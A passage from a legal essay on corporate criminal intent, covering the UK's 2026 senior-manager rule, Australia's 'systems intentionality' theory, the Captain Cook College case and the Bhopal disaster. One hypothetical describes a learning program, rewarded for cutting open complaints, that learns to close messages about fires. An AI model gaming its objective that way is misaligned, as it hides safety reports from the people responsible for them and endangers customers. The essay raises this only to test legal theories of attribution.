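Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) argues that a person's real influence matters more than their job title. The law firm expects the definition of "senior manager" to include some regional managers, heads of divisions, and senior finance and personnel staff. The Act does not define "substantial part". The manager of the kettle company's only factory would surely qualify, while the supervisor of its packing room probably would not.

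A manager can act within their authority without having permission to commit the crime. According to Osborne Clarke, it is enough that the manager was authorised to do that type of thing, or that someone in the position would ordinarily do it. A finance director who lies about the company's accounts is therefore acting within the scope of the job, even if the board has forbidden lying, while one who assaults a neighbour at the weekend is not. Violence can still fall within the rule. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the example of a senior doctor who uses the position to help someone harm patients.

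Section 250 does not require the manager to have intended to benefit the company. In Judge Posner's example of the embezzler, the American requirement of such an intent would protect the company from liability for its employee's fraud. Osborne Clarke warns that under section 250 a company could be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager diverted the company's own money. A court might avoid this result by holding that stealing from one's employer is outside the scope of one's authority, but the Act does not say so.

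Section 250 also gives a company no defence for having had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence, as Hargreaves (2026) emphasises in *Section 250*. Lord Reid thought it unjust to convict an employer who had done everything possible to prevent an offence. Parliament has now accepted that this can happen when a senior manager commits the crime. A good compliance programme may still persuade prosecutors that a case is not in the public interest, but the company then depends on their judgment.

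There is an exception if all the conduct that makes up the offence takes place outside the United Kingdom and the organisation would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. Suppose a law applies outside the United Kingdom only to British citizens and British companies. If a British manager of a French company breaks it in Paris, the manager commits an offence but the company does not. If the manager works for a British company, the exception does not apply, because that company would have broken the law by acting in the same way.

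### The old cases under the new rule

Section 250 would probably not have changed the outcome for Clement. He ran one of several hundred shops, and one shop is probably not a substantial part of Tesco's activities. A regional director would be more likely to count as a senior manager.

The Barclays case would look very different under section 250, because a chief executive plainly plays a significant role in running a bank and the section doesn't require "entire autonomy" over a particular deal. If a prosecutor proved facts like those the SFO alleged, the finance committee's power to refuse the deal would no longer protect the bank from conviction. The bank could apparently be guilty even if the committee had refused, provided that the executives had already formed a criminal conspiracy, a result that Davis found extraordinary.

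Courts have had little chance to settle such questions. Osborne Clarke reported on 20 July 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 rule, which took effect in December of that year. CMS expects early cases to test who counts as a senior manager and how far apparent authority extends.

### When no manager wants the result

Section 250 makes a company guilty of an offence that a senior manager has committed, and the Act defines a senior manager as "an individual". A prosecutor relying on the section must therefore show that a senior manager committed the offence, and cannot combine one manager's knowledge with another's conduct to create an offence that neither committed.

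CMS and Osborne Clarke both support this reading, writing that prosecutors must link the conduct to a particular senior manager. Before section 250 existed, Bant criticised attempts to extend the identification doctrine because they still depended on some natural person's state of mind. The new rule is open to the same criticism. It is also less ambitious than Lord Reid's theory, because it makes the company guilty of the manager's offence without treating the manager's mind as the company's.

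The three kettle directors who ship a faulty batch against their own judgment are all senior managers. Suppose that it is an offence to supply goods while consciously disregarding a serious risk of injury. If the director who doubts that the fault is harmless signs the shipping order anyway, he or she may commit the offence. If so, the company commits it too, even though the board voted two to one that the fault is harmless. But if the director whose only doubt is about the cost of repairs signs the order, the case is harder to prosecute, because the signatory was not aware of the risk. The case would then depend on whether the first director's part in the vote was itself an offence.

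The identification doctrine, which section 250 does not abolish, leaves slightly more room for group decisions. Citing the Scottish case *Transco v HM Advocate* (2004), Davis says the doctrine can apply to a committee's collective acts if the committee has the required knowledge. His summary does not suggest that a committee could know or intend something that none of its members did.

In the mountain hotel example, the technician and the clerk each know half of the problem, and neither is likely to be a senior manager. But suppose the company promotes them to head of engineering and head of sales, and they still never discuss the order. Both would now be senior managers, but neither would know that the company was sending the hotel kettles that would fail. The company would not commit an offence of knowingly supplying such kettles, because neither manager would have committed it.

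The manager who designed the complaints system intended it to hide messages about fire. If a senior manager committed an offence by setting up such a system today, the company would also be guilty, even after the manager left. But the kettle company's manager left years before section 250 came into force, and the employees who now run the system do not know what it does. The company's position could change if a senior manager discovered why the messages were disappearing and decided to leave the system as it was.

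## The company's own systems as its state of mind

English and American courts look for a guilty person whose state of mind can count as the company's. Australian law goes furthest towards finding the guilty state of mind in the company itself. It does so through a little-used section of the federal Criminal Code on corporate culture, and through Elise Bant's theory that a company's systems are its state of mind. Two judges of Australia's highest court applied that theory in 2024.

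### Corporate culture

Section 12.3 of the Criminal Code covers offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A court must attribute the required state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, much as in England. The section also lets the prosecutor prove that:

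- the company had a corporate culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the law in question; or
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it.

Suppose the kettle company's manual forbids shipping stock that has failed a test, but new dispatch clerks soon learn that nobody holds back an order in the last week of a quarter. A clerk who knows that a batch has failed ships it anyway. If knowingly supplying faulty goods is an offence, a prosecutor could rely on the unwritten rule rather than the manual. The company could then be guilty even if no director or manager had heard of the batch.

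Bant notes that the committee that proposed these provisions in 1992 drew on French's theory of corporate decisions, among others. But the provisions don't quite show that a company can intend what nobody in it intends. Under section 12.3, a court can attribute intention to a company that tolerated a practice or failed to build a better culture, but a company can tolerate a practice without aiming at it, and failing to build a better culture may only be negligent. Courts must also consider what the employee "who committed the offence" believed senior managers would allow, which suggests that the section's drafters expected at least one employee to be guilty.

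Prosecutors have seldom relied on corporate culture, so courts have said little about what the provisions mean. Parliament has also excluded the provisions from some laws that matter a great deal to large companies, including the chapter of the Corporations Act on financial services. Bant thinks the provisions have been more successful outside court, where they have led companies and regulators to take responsibility for systems that promote compliance. A 2021 royal commission on a casino operator in Victoria used the idea of corporate culture alongside Bant's model.

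### Reading intent from a system

A general culture does not tell a court exactly what a company was trying to do. A sales department may be careless about the law without meaning to deceive a particular group of customers. Bant designed Systems Intentionality to identify specific states of mind. Under this model, a court would take three steps:

1. It identifies the system of conduct that the company actually uses, which may differ from the one in its manual.
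2. It asks what that system is apt to produce, given how its parts fit together.
3. It reads the company's intention and knowledge from the answer.

Suppose the kettle company promises a refund to anyone whose kettle fails. To claim it, customers must ring a line that is open for two hours a day, ask for a form, and post it back within a week in the kettle's original carton. Few people manage this. The company's system is the procedure it actually uses, even if the brochure promises something simpler. Because that procedure is likely to make people give up, a court might conclude that the company intends to avoid paying refunds, without finding an employee who ever said so. The system can also show what the company knows. If the phone staff have a script for callers who have thrown the carton away, the company knows that customers do this.

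Bant defines a system as an organised set of methods for producing some outcome. Policies are systems described more generally, and practices are systems that develop without anyone planning them. Companies depend on systems more than people do, because companies have no natural memory and their staff come and go. A company can pursue a purpose for decades only if its procedures carry that purpose from one set of employees to the next.

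Bant claims that a system both reveals a company's intention and embodies it. A burglar's crowbar and gloves only reveal his intention to break in. The intention itself is in his mind, so a court has to infer it. Bant thinks a company's intention exists only in the system, so a court that has correctly described the system has found the intention and does not need to infer it. If so, the company could not defend itself merely by showing that every manager privately hoped for a different result.

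Bant's model resembles interpretivism, but the two can lead to different conclusions. An interpretivist has good reason to deny that the kettle company wants to hide complaints about fires, because nobody updates its complaints system to catch messages about "flames". Bant's model seems to imply that the company does intend to hide them, because it operates a procedure whose function is to keep reports of fires from its engineers. The company would then intend something that none of its employees intends.

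### Captain Cook College

Two judges used this kind of reasoning in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online vocational courses under a government loan scheme. The government paid a student's fees directly to the college, and the student owed the government that amount plus a 20% loan fee. Students repaid the debt through the tax system once they earned more than about A$54,000 a year. The debt arose just after the "census date", some weeks into the course, and a student who withdrew by that date owed nothing.

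About 90% of the college's students came through sales agents. According to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the college paid these agents 20% of a student's course fees once the student passed the census date, and recorded more than 200 complaints about them over two years. Agents might tell people that a course was free, offer them a laptop for signing up, or fill in the forms for them.

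Until September 2015 the college had two safeguards. Its staff telephoned each applicant, usually about 48 hours after receiving the enrolment papers, to check that they understood the debt and could do the course. The college also withdrew students it could not contact or who were not taking part before the census date. As a result, in the first half of 2015 the college had had some contact with every student who stayed enrolled past the census date.

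Agents disliked the safeguards, and some began sending students to other colleges. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*, the trial judge, Stewart (2021), examined what the managers wrote to one another about this. On 18 August 2015 the chief executive, Ian Cook, complained that the enrolment process was not competitive and said he wanted one that complied with the rules and was competitive enough for him to "regain market share". His colleague Ms Edwards replied that she also wanted a compliant and profitable process, but that it had to select students who were "ABLE and WILLING to do the course". She said the withdrawals were most critical for online students, because staff could not get to know them.

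A presentation the next day treated the safeguards as obstacles. It proposed letting agents ring the college as soon as they had completed an application, so that they could close the sale before leaving. It also proposed removing barriers to passing the census date, which Stewart took to mean the withdrawals. By Stewart's account, those at a management meeting that morning expected the changes to go ahead but had not "consciously decided or resolved" to make them. The managers drew up a project plan the following week, and the college introduced both changes on 7 September. An appeal court later called this a "deliberate decision" by the college, so the lack of a formal resolution at one meeting does not mean that the college made the changes without deciding to.

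The effects were dramatic:

| Measure | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average enrolments per month | 132 | 2,441 |
| Monthly income from the loan scheme | $326,125 (August 2015) | $13,931,625 (November 2015) |
| Monthly operating profit | $138,458 (August 2015) | $4,730,762 (November 2015) |

The college stopped enrolling students on 18 December 2015, after the government capped the loans for the following year. Of the 6,032 students who had enrolled under the new process and passed at least one census date, 86.5% never logged on to their course and 99.7% did not complete it (Stewart, 2025, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*). Agents signed up one man who had not agreed to take any course. The college claimed about $54.2 million in fees, and the government refused to pay about $28.9 million of that.

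The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, accused the college of unconscionable conduct, meaning commercial behaviour so far outside society's standards that it offends conscience. The statute expressly covers a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour", so the ACCC could challenge the enrolment process as a whole without proving what happened to each student.

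Stewart upheld the ACCC's case, finding that the college knew agents misbehaved and many applicants were unsuitable, but removed the safeguards to maximise profit. The college also knew that its extra income came largely from people who would get nothing from their courses, he found. The ACCC had not alleged dishonesty, and Stewart did not find any. On appeal, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, Wigney, O'Bryan and Downes (2023) upheld the finding about the college's system by two votes to one.

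### How the High Court divided

There was a risk that the college would enrol students who were unsuitable or did not know that they had enrolled. The college told the High Court that it had not acted unconscionably because it had wanted more students and had never intended this to happen. All seven judges rejected this defence and dismissed the appeal. They also held that Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, was liable for his part in the conduct. To be liable, he had to know the essential facts about the enrolment process, but he did not have to know that a court would call it unconscionable.

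The judges rejected the college's argument about intention for different reasons. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, with two others agreeing, held that the college could act unconscionably without intending the risks to materialise. They considered what the college could reasonably foresee to be relevant. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), a blog post that reproduces much of their judgment, also records their view that the college's argument relied on an incomplete account of the facts.

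Justices Gordon and Edelman held instead that the college intended the risks to materialise. As Ashurst explains, both reasoned that the design of a system reveals a company's intention and gives effect to it. The college sought profit by removing the protection against unwitting and unsuitable enrolments. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, quotes Gordon's statement that corporations "think" and act through systems. Edelman called his version "systems liability", which he said lets a court establish a company's state of mind without evidence about any responsible individual.

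It is less clear how many of the other judges agreed. Bant thinks Justices Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. But Beech-Jones also agreed with Gageler and Jagot, who did not need to find that the college intended the risks to materialise. A later court could therefore count two to four judges in favour of the theory, and the appeal would have failed even without it.

Two days after the ruling, Bant (2024) wrote in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* that Gordon and Edelman had arguably set out general theories for both civil and criminal law. Her 2025 article is more cautious and accepts that the court's endorsement was partial. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* makes the bolder claim that the decision affects virtually every kind of corporate wrongdoing. The case is a weak basis for predictions about fraud, because fraud normally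 requires dishonesty and nobody had accused the college of that.

### After the ruling

In May 2025 Stewart imposed penalties of $20.75 million on the college, $10 million on Site and $400,000 on Wills. He also banned Wills from managing companies for three years. The college and Site had already gone into administration, a form of insolvency, so the government may never collect most of the money.

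Site, the parent company, was liable through ordinary attribution. A statute treated Wills's knowledge and conduct as Site's, so the court needed to establish his state of mind. Bant's 2025 article suggests a more direct route, because a group of companies often works as one coordinated system, which can show what the parent itself intends. Site had set the college's budget expectations, reviewed its performance and pressed it to change its enrolment process. On Bant's approach, a court could examine that arrangement as Site's own system while still treating the two companies as separate legal persons.

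LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reads the High Court's decision more narrowly. It describes a company as a legal construct that can think and act only through human beings. It accepts that courts can find a company's intention directly in its systems "in an appropriate case", but leaves lawyers to work out which cases are appropriate.

### Letting jurors infer what a company intended

Diamantis made a related proposal for American law in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016). Jurors already infer what a person intended from circumstantial evidence, such as what the person did, said and stood to gain. Diamantis would let them infer a company's intent in the same way, from its conduct as a whole, without having to find one employee who had the required state of mind. The proposal relies on research suggesting that people readily attribute mental states to organised groups.

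Unlike in Bant's model, Diamantis's jurors still make an inference, which further evidence can overturn. Suppose they learn that the kettle company closed every message about fire for ten years while its sales kept growing. They may well infer that it meant to hide the danger. If they then learn that a former manager wrote the rule and no current employee knew about it, some will probably change their minds. On Bant's model, the same discovery matters less, because the company was still operating the system.

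Diamantis's proposal is easier to explain to a jury but gives jurors less guidance. In Knobe's experiment, people were more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful than when it was beneficial. Jurors who have just heard about a house fire might make the same mistake about the kettle company. Bant's steps could help, because they require a court to describe how the system worked before deciding what it was for.

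### When software carries out the system

A company can automate a system so thoroughly that no employee takes part in it. That doesn't settle whether any resulting intention belongs to the programmer, the software or the company.

The Singapore Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell one currency at about 250 times its market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the program's owner could not take advantage of an obvious mistake. Because the program had only followed its instructions, the majority considered what its programmer knew or had in mind, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. This approach works well when one person writes a program that only follows its instructions. It is harder to apply when a company buys software from a supplier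 who knows nothing about how the company will use it.

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. The argument adapts an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagine a man with memory loss named Otto. Otto writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it as other people use their memories. Similarly, a company's software could be part of the company's mind if the company relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook.

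Drawing on this argument, Bant similarly concludes that a company's system can embody its intention even if automated processes replace all the people in it. Like a paper form, the software needs no intentions of its own. If the kettle company replaces its refund staff with a website that rejects every claim made without a carton, the company still intends to avoid paying refunds.

Intent is harder to attribute to a company when its software learns. Suppose the kettle company rewards a program for reducing the number of open complaints, and the program learns to close messages about fires because that works best. The company chose the target but not the method. Under Diamantis's theory, the method could count as the company's decision if the program plays a large enough role in the company's decision-making. Bant could say that the company adopted a system apt to close complaints, but that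 would not show that it adopted the concealment of fires in particular. The case for intent would be stronger if the company discovered what the program was doing and kept using it.

In Lawyers Weekly's *High Court decision a gamechanger for corporate fraudsters*, Bant suggests that the same reasoning could apply to "robodebt", an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to wrongly demand money from welfare recipients. Elsewhere, Bant argues that looking for a minister's or official's private purposes can distract from the organisation's own fault.

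### Effects, aims and bad design

One danger is that a court will mistake a system's effects for its purpose. The kettle company's delivery system uses thin cartons and tends to loosen one switch in a thousand, but the company does not intend to loosen switches. Bant can reply that a system is an organised way of achieving something, and that the loose switches do nothing to help the company deliver kettles, since the system would work just as well without them.

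This distinction helps explain why the college is a stronger case of intent than Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's false accounts earned it little, so it could have met its aim of high sales without them. The college's extra income depended heavily on students whom the old safeguards would have removed, so keeping them enrolled was a means of making money, not just a side effect.

It is less certain that the college intended those students to be unaware of their enrolment. Their ignorance was useful to the college, because people who knew about the debt and did not want the course would probably have withdrawn, but that does not prove the college intended it. The college also investigated complaints and reversed enrolments when it found that an agent had behaved unethically. This counts against an intention to profit from misconduct, although it did not restore the safeguards that would have protected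 students who never complained.

Bad design can also look like malice. Suppose one department of the kettle company shortened the refund line's hours to save on wages, another introduced the form to prevent fraud, and a third asked for the carton so that engineers could study the damage. Nobody noticed that the three rules together made refunds almost impossible. Because Bant accepts that practices can develop without a plan, the result might count under her model as a deliberate scheme to avoid paying.

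A defender could reply that the inference of intent would be much stronger if the company learned why refunds fell and left the rules alone. But this reply relies on what people in the company learned, as well as on the system's structure. Stewart also relied on evidence from people. He said that the case would have been "quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it, and he read its managers' emails and presentations to find out what it was trying to do.

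Bant could reasonably compare these documents to an architect's notes, which show what a building is for without being part of it. But this comparison makes it harder to claim that the system embodies the intention. Two colleges could run identical enrolment processes, one designed to increase profits and the other a failed attempt to help students. If the colleges have different intentions, the difference must lie partly in the history of each process and people's reasons for adopting it.

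The college's managers chose to remove the safeguards. The ACCC's *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties* reports that Cook later admitted he was knowingly concerned in the unconscionable conduct. An individualist can therefore explain the college's conduct by what Cook and his colleagues knew and wanted. Bant's supporters can correctly reply that Gordon and Edelman did not base the college's intention on any manager's state of mind, but the case does not show whether their reasoning would hold for a system that no current manager chose.

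Suppose a new owner buys the kettle company and replaces every manager on the same day. If the company's complaints system embodies an intention to conceal fires, the company still has that intention the next morning, before the new managers have had any chance to discover it. A court could avoid this result by holding that a company adopts an inherited system only after having a reasonable opportunity to review it. The company's intention would then depend partly on what its managers could have found out, which is usually a question about negligence.

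## Bhopal: a disaster that nobody is shown to have wanted

The gas leak at Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 to 3 December 1984 killed thousands of people, and the criminal case over it centred on negligence. A company can be responsible for a result without intending it. So even if the company was to blame for the deaths and nobody there wanted them, it does not follow that the company had a guilty intention that none of its employees had. The evidence also raises the separate question of how much people at each level of the company knew about the danger.

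### The night of the leak

Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL) made a pesticide called Sevin at a plant in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh. The American company Union Carbide Corporation owned 50.9% of UCIL. One of the pesticide's ingredients was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at about 39°C and is highly poisonous when inhaled. A partly buried tank, number 610, held about 42 tonnes of it.

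That evening, roughly half a tonne of water entered the tank. Water and MIC react to produce dimethylurea, carbon dioxide and heat:

2 CH₃NCO + H₂O → (CH₃NH)₂CO + CO₂ + heat

This reaction alone would not have emptied the tank. *Keshub Mahindra v. State Of M.P* (1996), a Supreme Court of India judgment, quotes a study by government-appointed scientists that the prosecution relied on. According to the study, that much water would have reacted with only three or four tonnes of MIC and gradually warmed the tank to about 70°C. But MIC also reacts with itself, and traces of metal speed this up. Some of the plant's pipes were made of carbon steel, which can corrode and contaminate the tank. As the MIC reacted with itself, it produced more heat, which sped up the reaction, and the temperature rose to about 250°C.

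Staff noticed nothing unusual about the tank's pressure before the shift changed at 10.45 p.m. Soon afterwards they found a leak, and the pressure went off the scale. Gas began escaping in large quantities at about half past midnight. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* puts the release at about 40 tons over 90 minutes and says the vapour, which was heavier than air, spread through nearby settlements. Prosecutors said that the plant's officials did not warn residents, and that the first word was of an ammonia leak.

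The plant had several systems for preventing or limiting such a release. The judgment in the criminal trial, *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal, 2010), and *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014), by the chemical engineer Fiona Macleod, describe their condition that night.

| System | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC below 15°C, and preferably near 0°C | Switched off |
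| Nitrogen | Keep the tank under pressure so that nothing could flow in | Pressure low since 22 October |
| Temperature gauge | Give early warning of a reaction | Out of order |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Not working |
| Flare tower | Burn off escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from another tank in an emergency | Accounts differ on whether it was empty |
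| Water spray | Contain a leak near the ground | Could not reach the top of the vent |

Macleod concludes that if these systems had worked as designed, they could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. Prosecutors thought the design was also at fault, since even a working scrubber was too small for such a release. Keeping so much in one tank made the leak worse. The government's scientists estimated that no more than a fifth of a tonne would have leaked if the plant had kept the same 42 tonnes in 210 steel drums.

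The number of deaths is still disputed. The criminal charges listed 3,828. By October 2022 the government had counted 5,479 for compensation, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives up to 30,000. The estimates differ partly because some include people who died years later. A precise total is probably impossible to establish, because nobody measured people's exposure at the time and many survivors left the area.

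### The sabotage account

Union Carbide blamed sabotage, saying that a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a water hose to tank 610. The consultancy Arthur D. Little investigated for the company, and Kalelkar (1988) presented the sabotage case in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers notes that Union Carbide used the paper to publish information that had become available since its 1985 report.

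Macleod lists the evidence for sabotage: disgruntled employees, a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running, signs that someone had altered the log sheets, and a commotion during a tea break. All of it is circumstantial, and everyone who was on shift disputes the sabotage account.

The main alternative is that water entered the tank by accident while workers were flushing out pipes that evening. They should first have fitted a metal disc called a slip blind to stop water from flowing the wrong way. Saleem Khan, one of the two men doing the work, testified that nobody had told him to fit one. The other, Abdul Rehman, said there was no disc on the side of the pipe leading towards the tanks. Water could then have leaked past a valve and travelled through the vent pipes to the tank, where the nitrogen pressure was too low to keep it out.

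Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) calls this the most widely accepted theory, but adds that nobody will ever know exactly how the water got in. ARIA (2014), a French government accident report, also says the water entered by accident. Critics reply that the water had to climb seven metres and travel about 150 metres through pipes, probably without enough pressure. The workers' supervisor testified that a valve on the route was closed. Investigators who drilled into the vent pipe two months later found no water.

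The residue in the tank somewhat supports the cleaning theory because it contained sodium, which is present in the scrubber's caustic soda. The trial court reasoned that ordinary water alone could not have brought in the sodium, so the water had probably come through the vent pipes. This counts against a hose connected directly to the tank, though the defence questioned the samples. The court also admitted that the witnesses' evidence left the route uncertain. Macleod mentions that water may instead have seeped in over several weeks, or that a worker trying to restore the nitrogen pressure may have connected a water hose by mistake.

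Even if the sabotage account is true, it isn't evidence that the company wanted to release the gas. The saboteur would be an employee who wanted something the company did not, and someone who wanted to ruin a tank of chemicals may not have wanted to kill anyone. Union Carbide argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice. That argument may account for how the water got in, but it doesn't explain why the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of use.

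### Who decided what, and who knew what

The American parent company supplied the design and safety information under a 1973 agreement, and its experts supervised the plant's construction. In its manual, the company warned against letting MIC become warm or contaminated, and recommended tanks twice as large as the volume stored. In 1982, after a maintenance fitter died, it sent inspectors, who praised the operating procedures but listed ten major concerns, including possible releases of toxic material from the MIC unit and storage areas.

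The inspectors also doubted whether the relief valve on one tank could cope with a runaway reaction. This seems to have been an indoor tank that fed the pesticide unit, although the Supreme Court of India later described it as the source of the disaster. The gas escaped from a buried storage tank. The inspectors' report shows that the parent's engineers foresaw a serious leak, but not that they expected one to kill thousands of people.

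UCIL's directors and senior officers were running a plant that lost about 50 million rupees in the first ten months of 1984. Macleod describes a series of savings that ended with a 1983 programme of "savage cuts" to staffing, maintenance and training. In October 1984, Union Carbide's regional office in Hong Kong asked UCIL's vice-president, Kishore Kamdar, about dismantling the MIC plant and shipping it abroad. He sent a cost estimate on 29 November, days before the leak. Prosecutors argued that managers had lost interest in running the plant safely. The defence replied that the board had no plan to move the plant.

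UCIL knew that MIC was dangerous. In November 1982, when it wanted the government to extend the agreement with its parent, it described making MIC as "extremely hazardous". It is less clear what its most senior people knew about the state of the equipment. The chairman, Keshub Mahindra, was a non-executive, and the managing director, Vijay Gokhale, worked in Bombay. Gokhale's lawyers said he had no connection with the company's day-to-day affairs.

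The managers in Bhopal were closer to the equipment. J. Mukund, the works manager, received the 1982 inspection report and sent the Americans a plan for correcting the faults. One witness said the plant never corrected them. The defence said it had, but the court found no proof of this. A defence witness testified that the orders to shut down the refrigeration came from Warren Woomer, an American who had run the plant until December 1982, and S. P. Choudhary, the production manager. Another employee said managers decided in February 1984 that they no longer needed the refrigeration.

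The managers may have honestly believed that storing MIC without refrigeration was safe. A 1979 report had said that commercial MIC could be stored at ambient temperature, and the plant had reportedly run for two or three years without refrigeration and without a serious leak. The court rejected this defence because the company's manuals said otherwise and the managers, as qualified chemical engineers, should have known better.

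The operators had the least control over these decisions. Managers cut the MIC plant's operators from eight to six in January 1983. If the cleaning theory is right, Khan and Rehman's work let the water in, but there is no sign that they expected it to reach the tank.

The Indian government licensed the manufacture of MIC-based pesticides in 1975 and extended UCIL's agreement with its parent in 1983. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, the government held a 22% stake in UCIL, and the site was zoned only for light industry and commerce. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had published warnings that the trial court thought should have alarmed UCIL and the government. The court held the national government, and to a lesser extent the government of Madhya Pradesh, partly responsible for the scale of the disaster.

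Nobody at any of these levels is shown to have wanted a mass release. Some had good reason to foresee a dangerous leak, but there is much less evidence that anyone thought one was likely.

### What the courts decided

In 1985 the Indian government passed a law allowing it to represent the victims. An American court declined to hear the case, so the government sued Union Carbide in a Bhopal court for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989 the Supreme Court of India approved a settlement that required Union Carbide to pay $470 million and ended all civil and criminal proceedings. No court had found the company liable. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the payment but allowed the criminal cases to resume.

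Prosecutors charged UCIL and its managers with culpable homicide, alleging that they knew the escape of gas was likely to cause death. The Supreme Court of India quashed these charges on 13 September 1996. The prosecution had not suggested that the accused had "an intention to kill any human being", and the Court said that it could not have done so. The Court also found that the evidence did not show, even provisionally, that the accused knew that running the plant that night was likely to kill people. It substituted a charge of causing death by a rash or negligent act, which carries a maximum sentence of two years.

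Prosecutors alleged that UCIL shared its managers' "common knowledge" of the danger and did nothing, so the charge against the company did not rely on a separate corporate aim. The Supreme Court allowed the lesser charge to go ahead on a similar basis. UCIL and three senior officers were in overall charge, so a trial court could consider whether they shared the local managers' knowledge of the plant's defects.

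On 7 June 2010 the trial court convicted UCIL and seven of its former managers, including Mahindra, Gokhale and Mukund. It sentenced the managers to two years in prison. Macleod reports that the court also fined them 100,000 rupees each, about $2,100, and released them on bail. Union Carbide and its former chairman, Warren Anderson, who died in 2014, never appeared for trial. Frontline's *A rap for the CBI* (2002) describes how investigators had tried to reduce the charge against Anderson to negligence and a Bhopal magistrate had refused.

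After the convictions, India's Central Bureau of Investigation asked the Supreme Court to withdraw its 1996 ruling so that the managers could face the more serious charge. Chief Justice Kapadia (2011) dismissed the request in *C.B.I. & Others v. Keshub Mahindra*. He explained that the 1996 ruling considered only the evidence available then, and that a lower court could still consider a more serious charge if the trial had produced more evidence. The 1996 ruling therefore leaves open whether anyone knew the leak was likely. Appeals over the charges and sentences were still pending when Kapadia dismissed the request.

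The government also asked the Supreme Court of India to make Union Carbide pay more. The 1989 settlement was based on assumed figures of 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but by October 2022 the government had counted 5,479 deaths and 527,727 minor injuries. The Court refused on 14 March 2023. It held that it could set a settlement aside for fraud but could not add to a valid one, and the government had not alleged fraud. It also criticised the government for never taking out the insurance for future victims that the 1991 ruling had required. Venkatesan (2023), in *Supreme Court's Curative Order Has Made Justice For Bhopal Gas Tragedy Survivors*, wrote that the decision raised serious questions about the Court's approach to survivors' grievances.

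### Absolute liability

In December 1985, a year after Bhopal, oleum gas leaked from a Delhi factory owned by the Shriram group. In December 1986, the Supreme Court responded with a new rule in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*. Under this rule, a business that carries on a hazardous activity owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that the activity harms nobody. If an accident does harm people, the business must compensate them, even if it took all reasonable care. A larger and more prosperous business may have to pay more.

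The Indian rule goes further than the strict liability that English courts developed from the nineteenth-century case *Rylands v Fletcher*. The English rule also makes people pay for harm when dangerous things they keep on their land escape, without proof of carelessness, but it has exceptions, such as when a stranger caused the escape. The Indian rule has no such exceptions, so a chemical company could not avoid paying victims by proving sabotage. The Court reasoned that a business which profits from a dangerous activity should treat the cost of accidents as an overhead, and that it is in the best position to discover the dangers and guard against them.

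Because Union Carbide settled, no court applied the absolute liability rule to it in a final judgment. The rule may even have made a settlement more attractive. India's Supreme Court noted in 2023 that Union Carbide's Indian assets were worth only about a billion rupees, so the government would have had to collect any larger award through American courts. Those courts might have refused to enforce a judgment based on absolute liability, because American law used strict liability instead.

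A victim who relies on absolute liability does not have to prove anyone's state of mind. The business has to pay whether its managers were careful, careless or malicious, so an order to pay would not show that the business intended the harm, or even that it was at fault.

### Whether the company intended the deaths

Bhopal strongly supports the view that a company can be responsible for something that none of its employees wanted. UCIL stored a large quantity of a deadly chemical near people's homes and controlled the equipment that was supposed to contain it. The company would have owed the victims something whether the water came from careless cleaning, a mistaken connection or sabotage.

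None of this suggests that the company aimed at the deaths. A goal of reducing losses would explain the cuts to staff and maintenance, but the leak did not serve that goal. The company was also looking for a way to sell or move the plant when the leak happened. Bant, who looks for a company's intention in its systems, could say that UCIL ran the plant in a way designed to save money. The deaths were not a means of saving money, so they were a by-product, like the kettle company's loose switches. An important difference is that the kettle company, unlike UCIL, had not been warned about the problem, which in its case was the cartons.

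Keeping 42 tonnes of MIC with the refrigeration, nitrogen, scrubber and flare all out of use is a better candidate for something that the company did and no employee chose. These safeguards went out of use at different times, apparently for different reasons, and there is no evidence that anyone ever decided to do without all four. But separate decisions don't add up to a plan unless something coordinates them, and a lack of coordination seems to have been part of the problem.

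### Evidence of recklessness or knowledge

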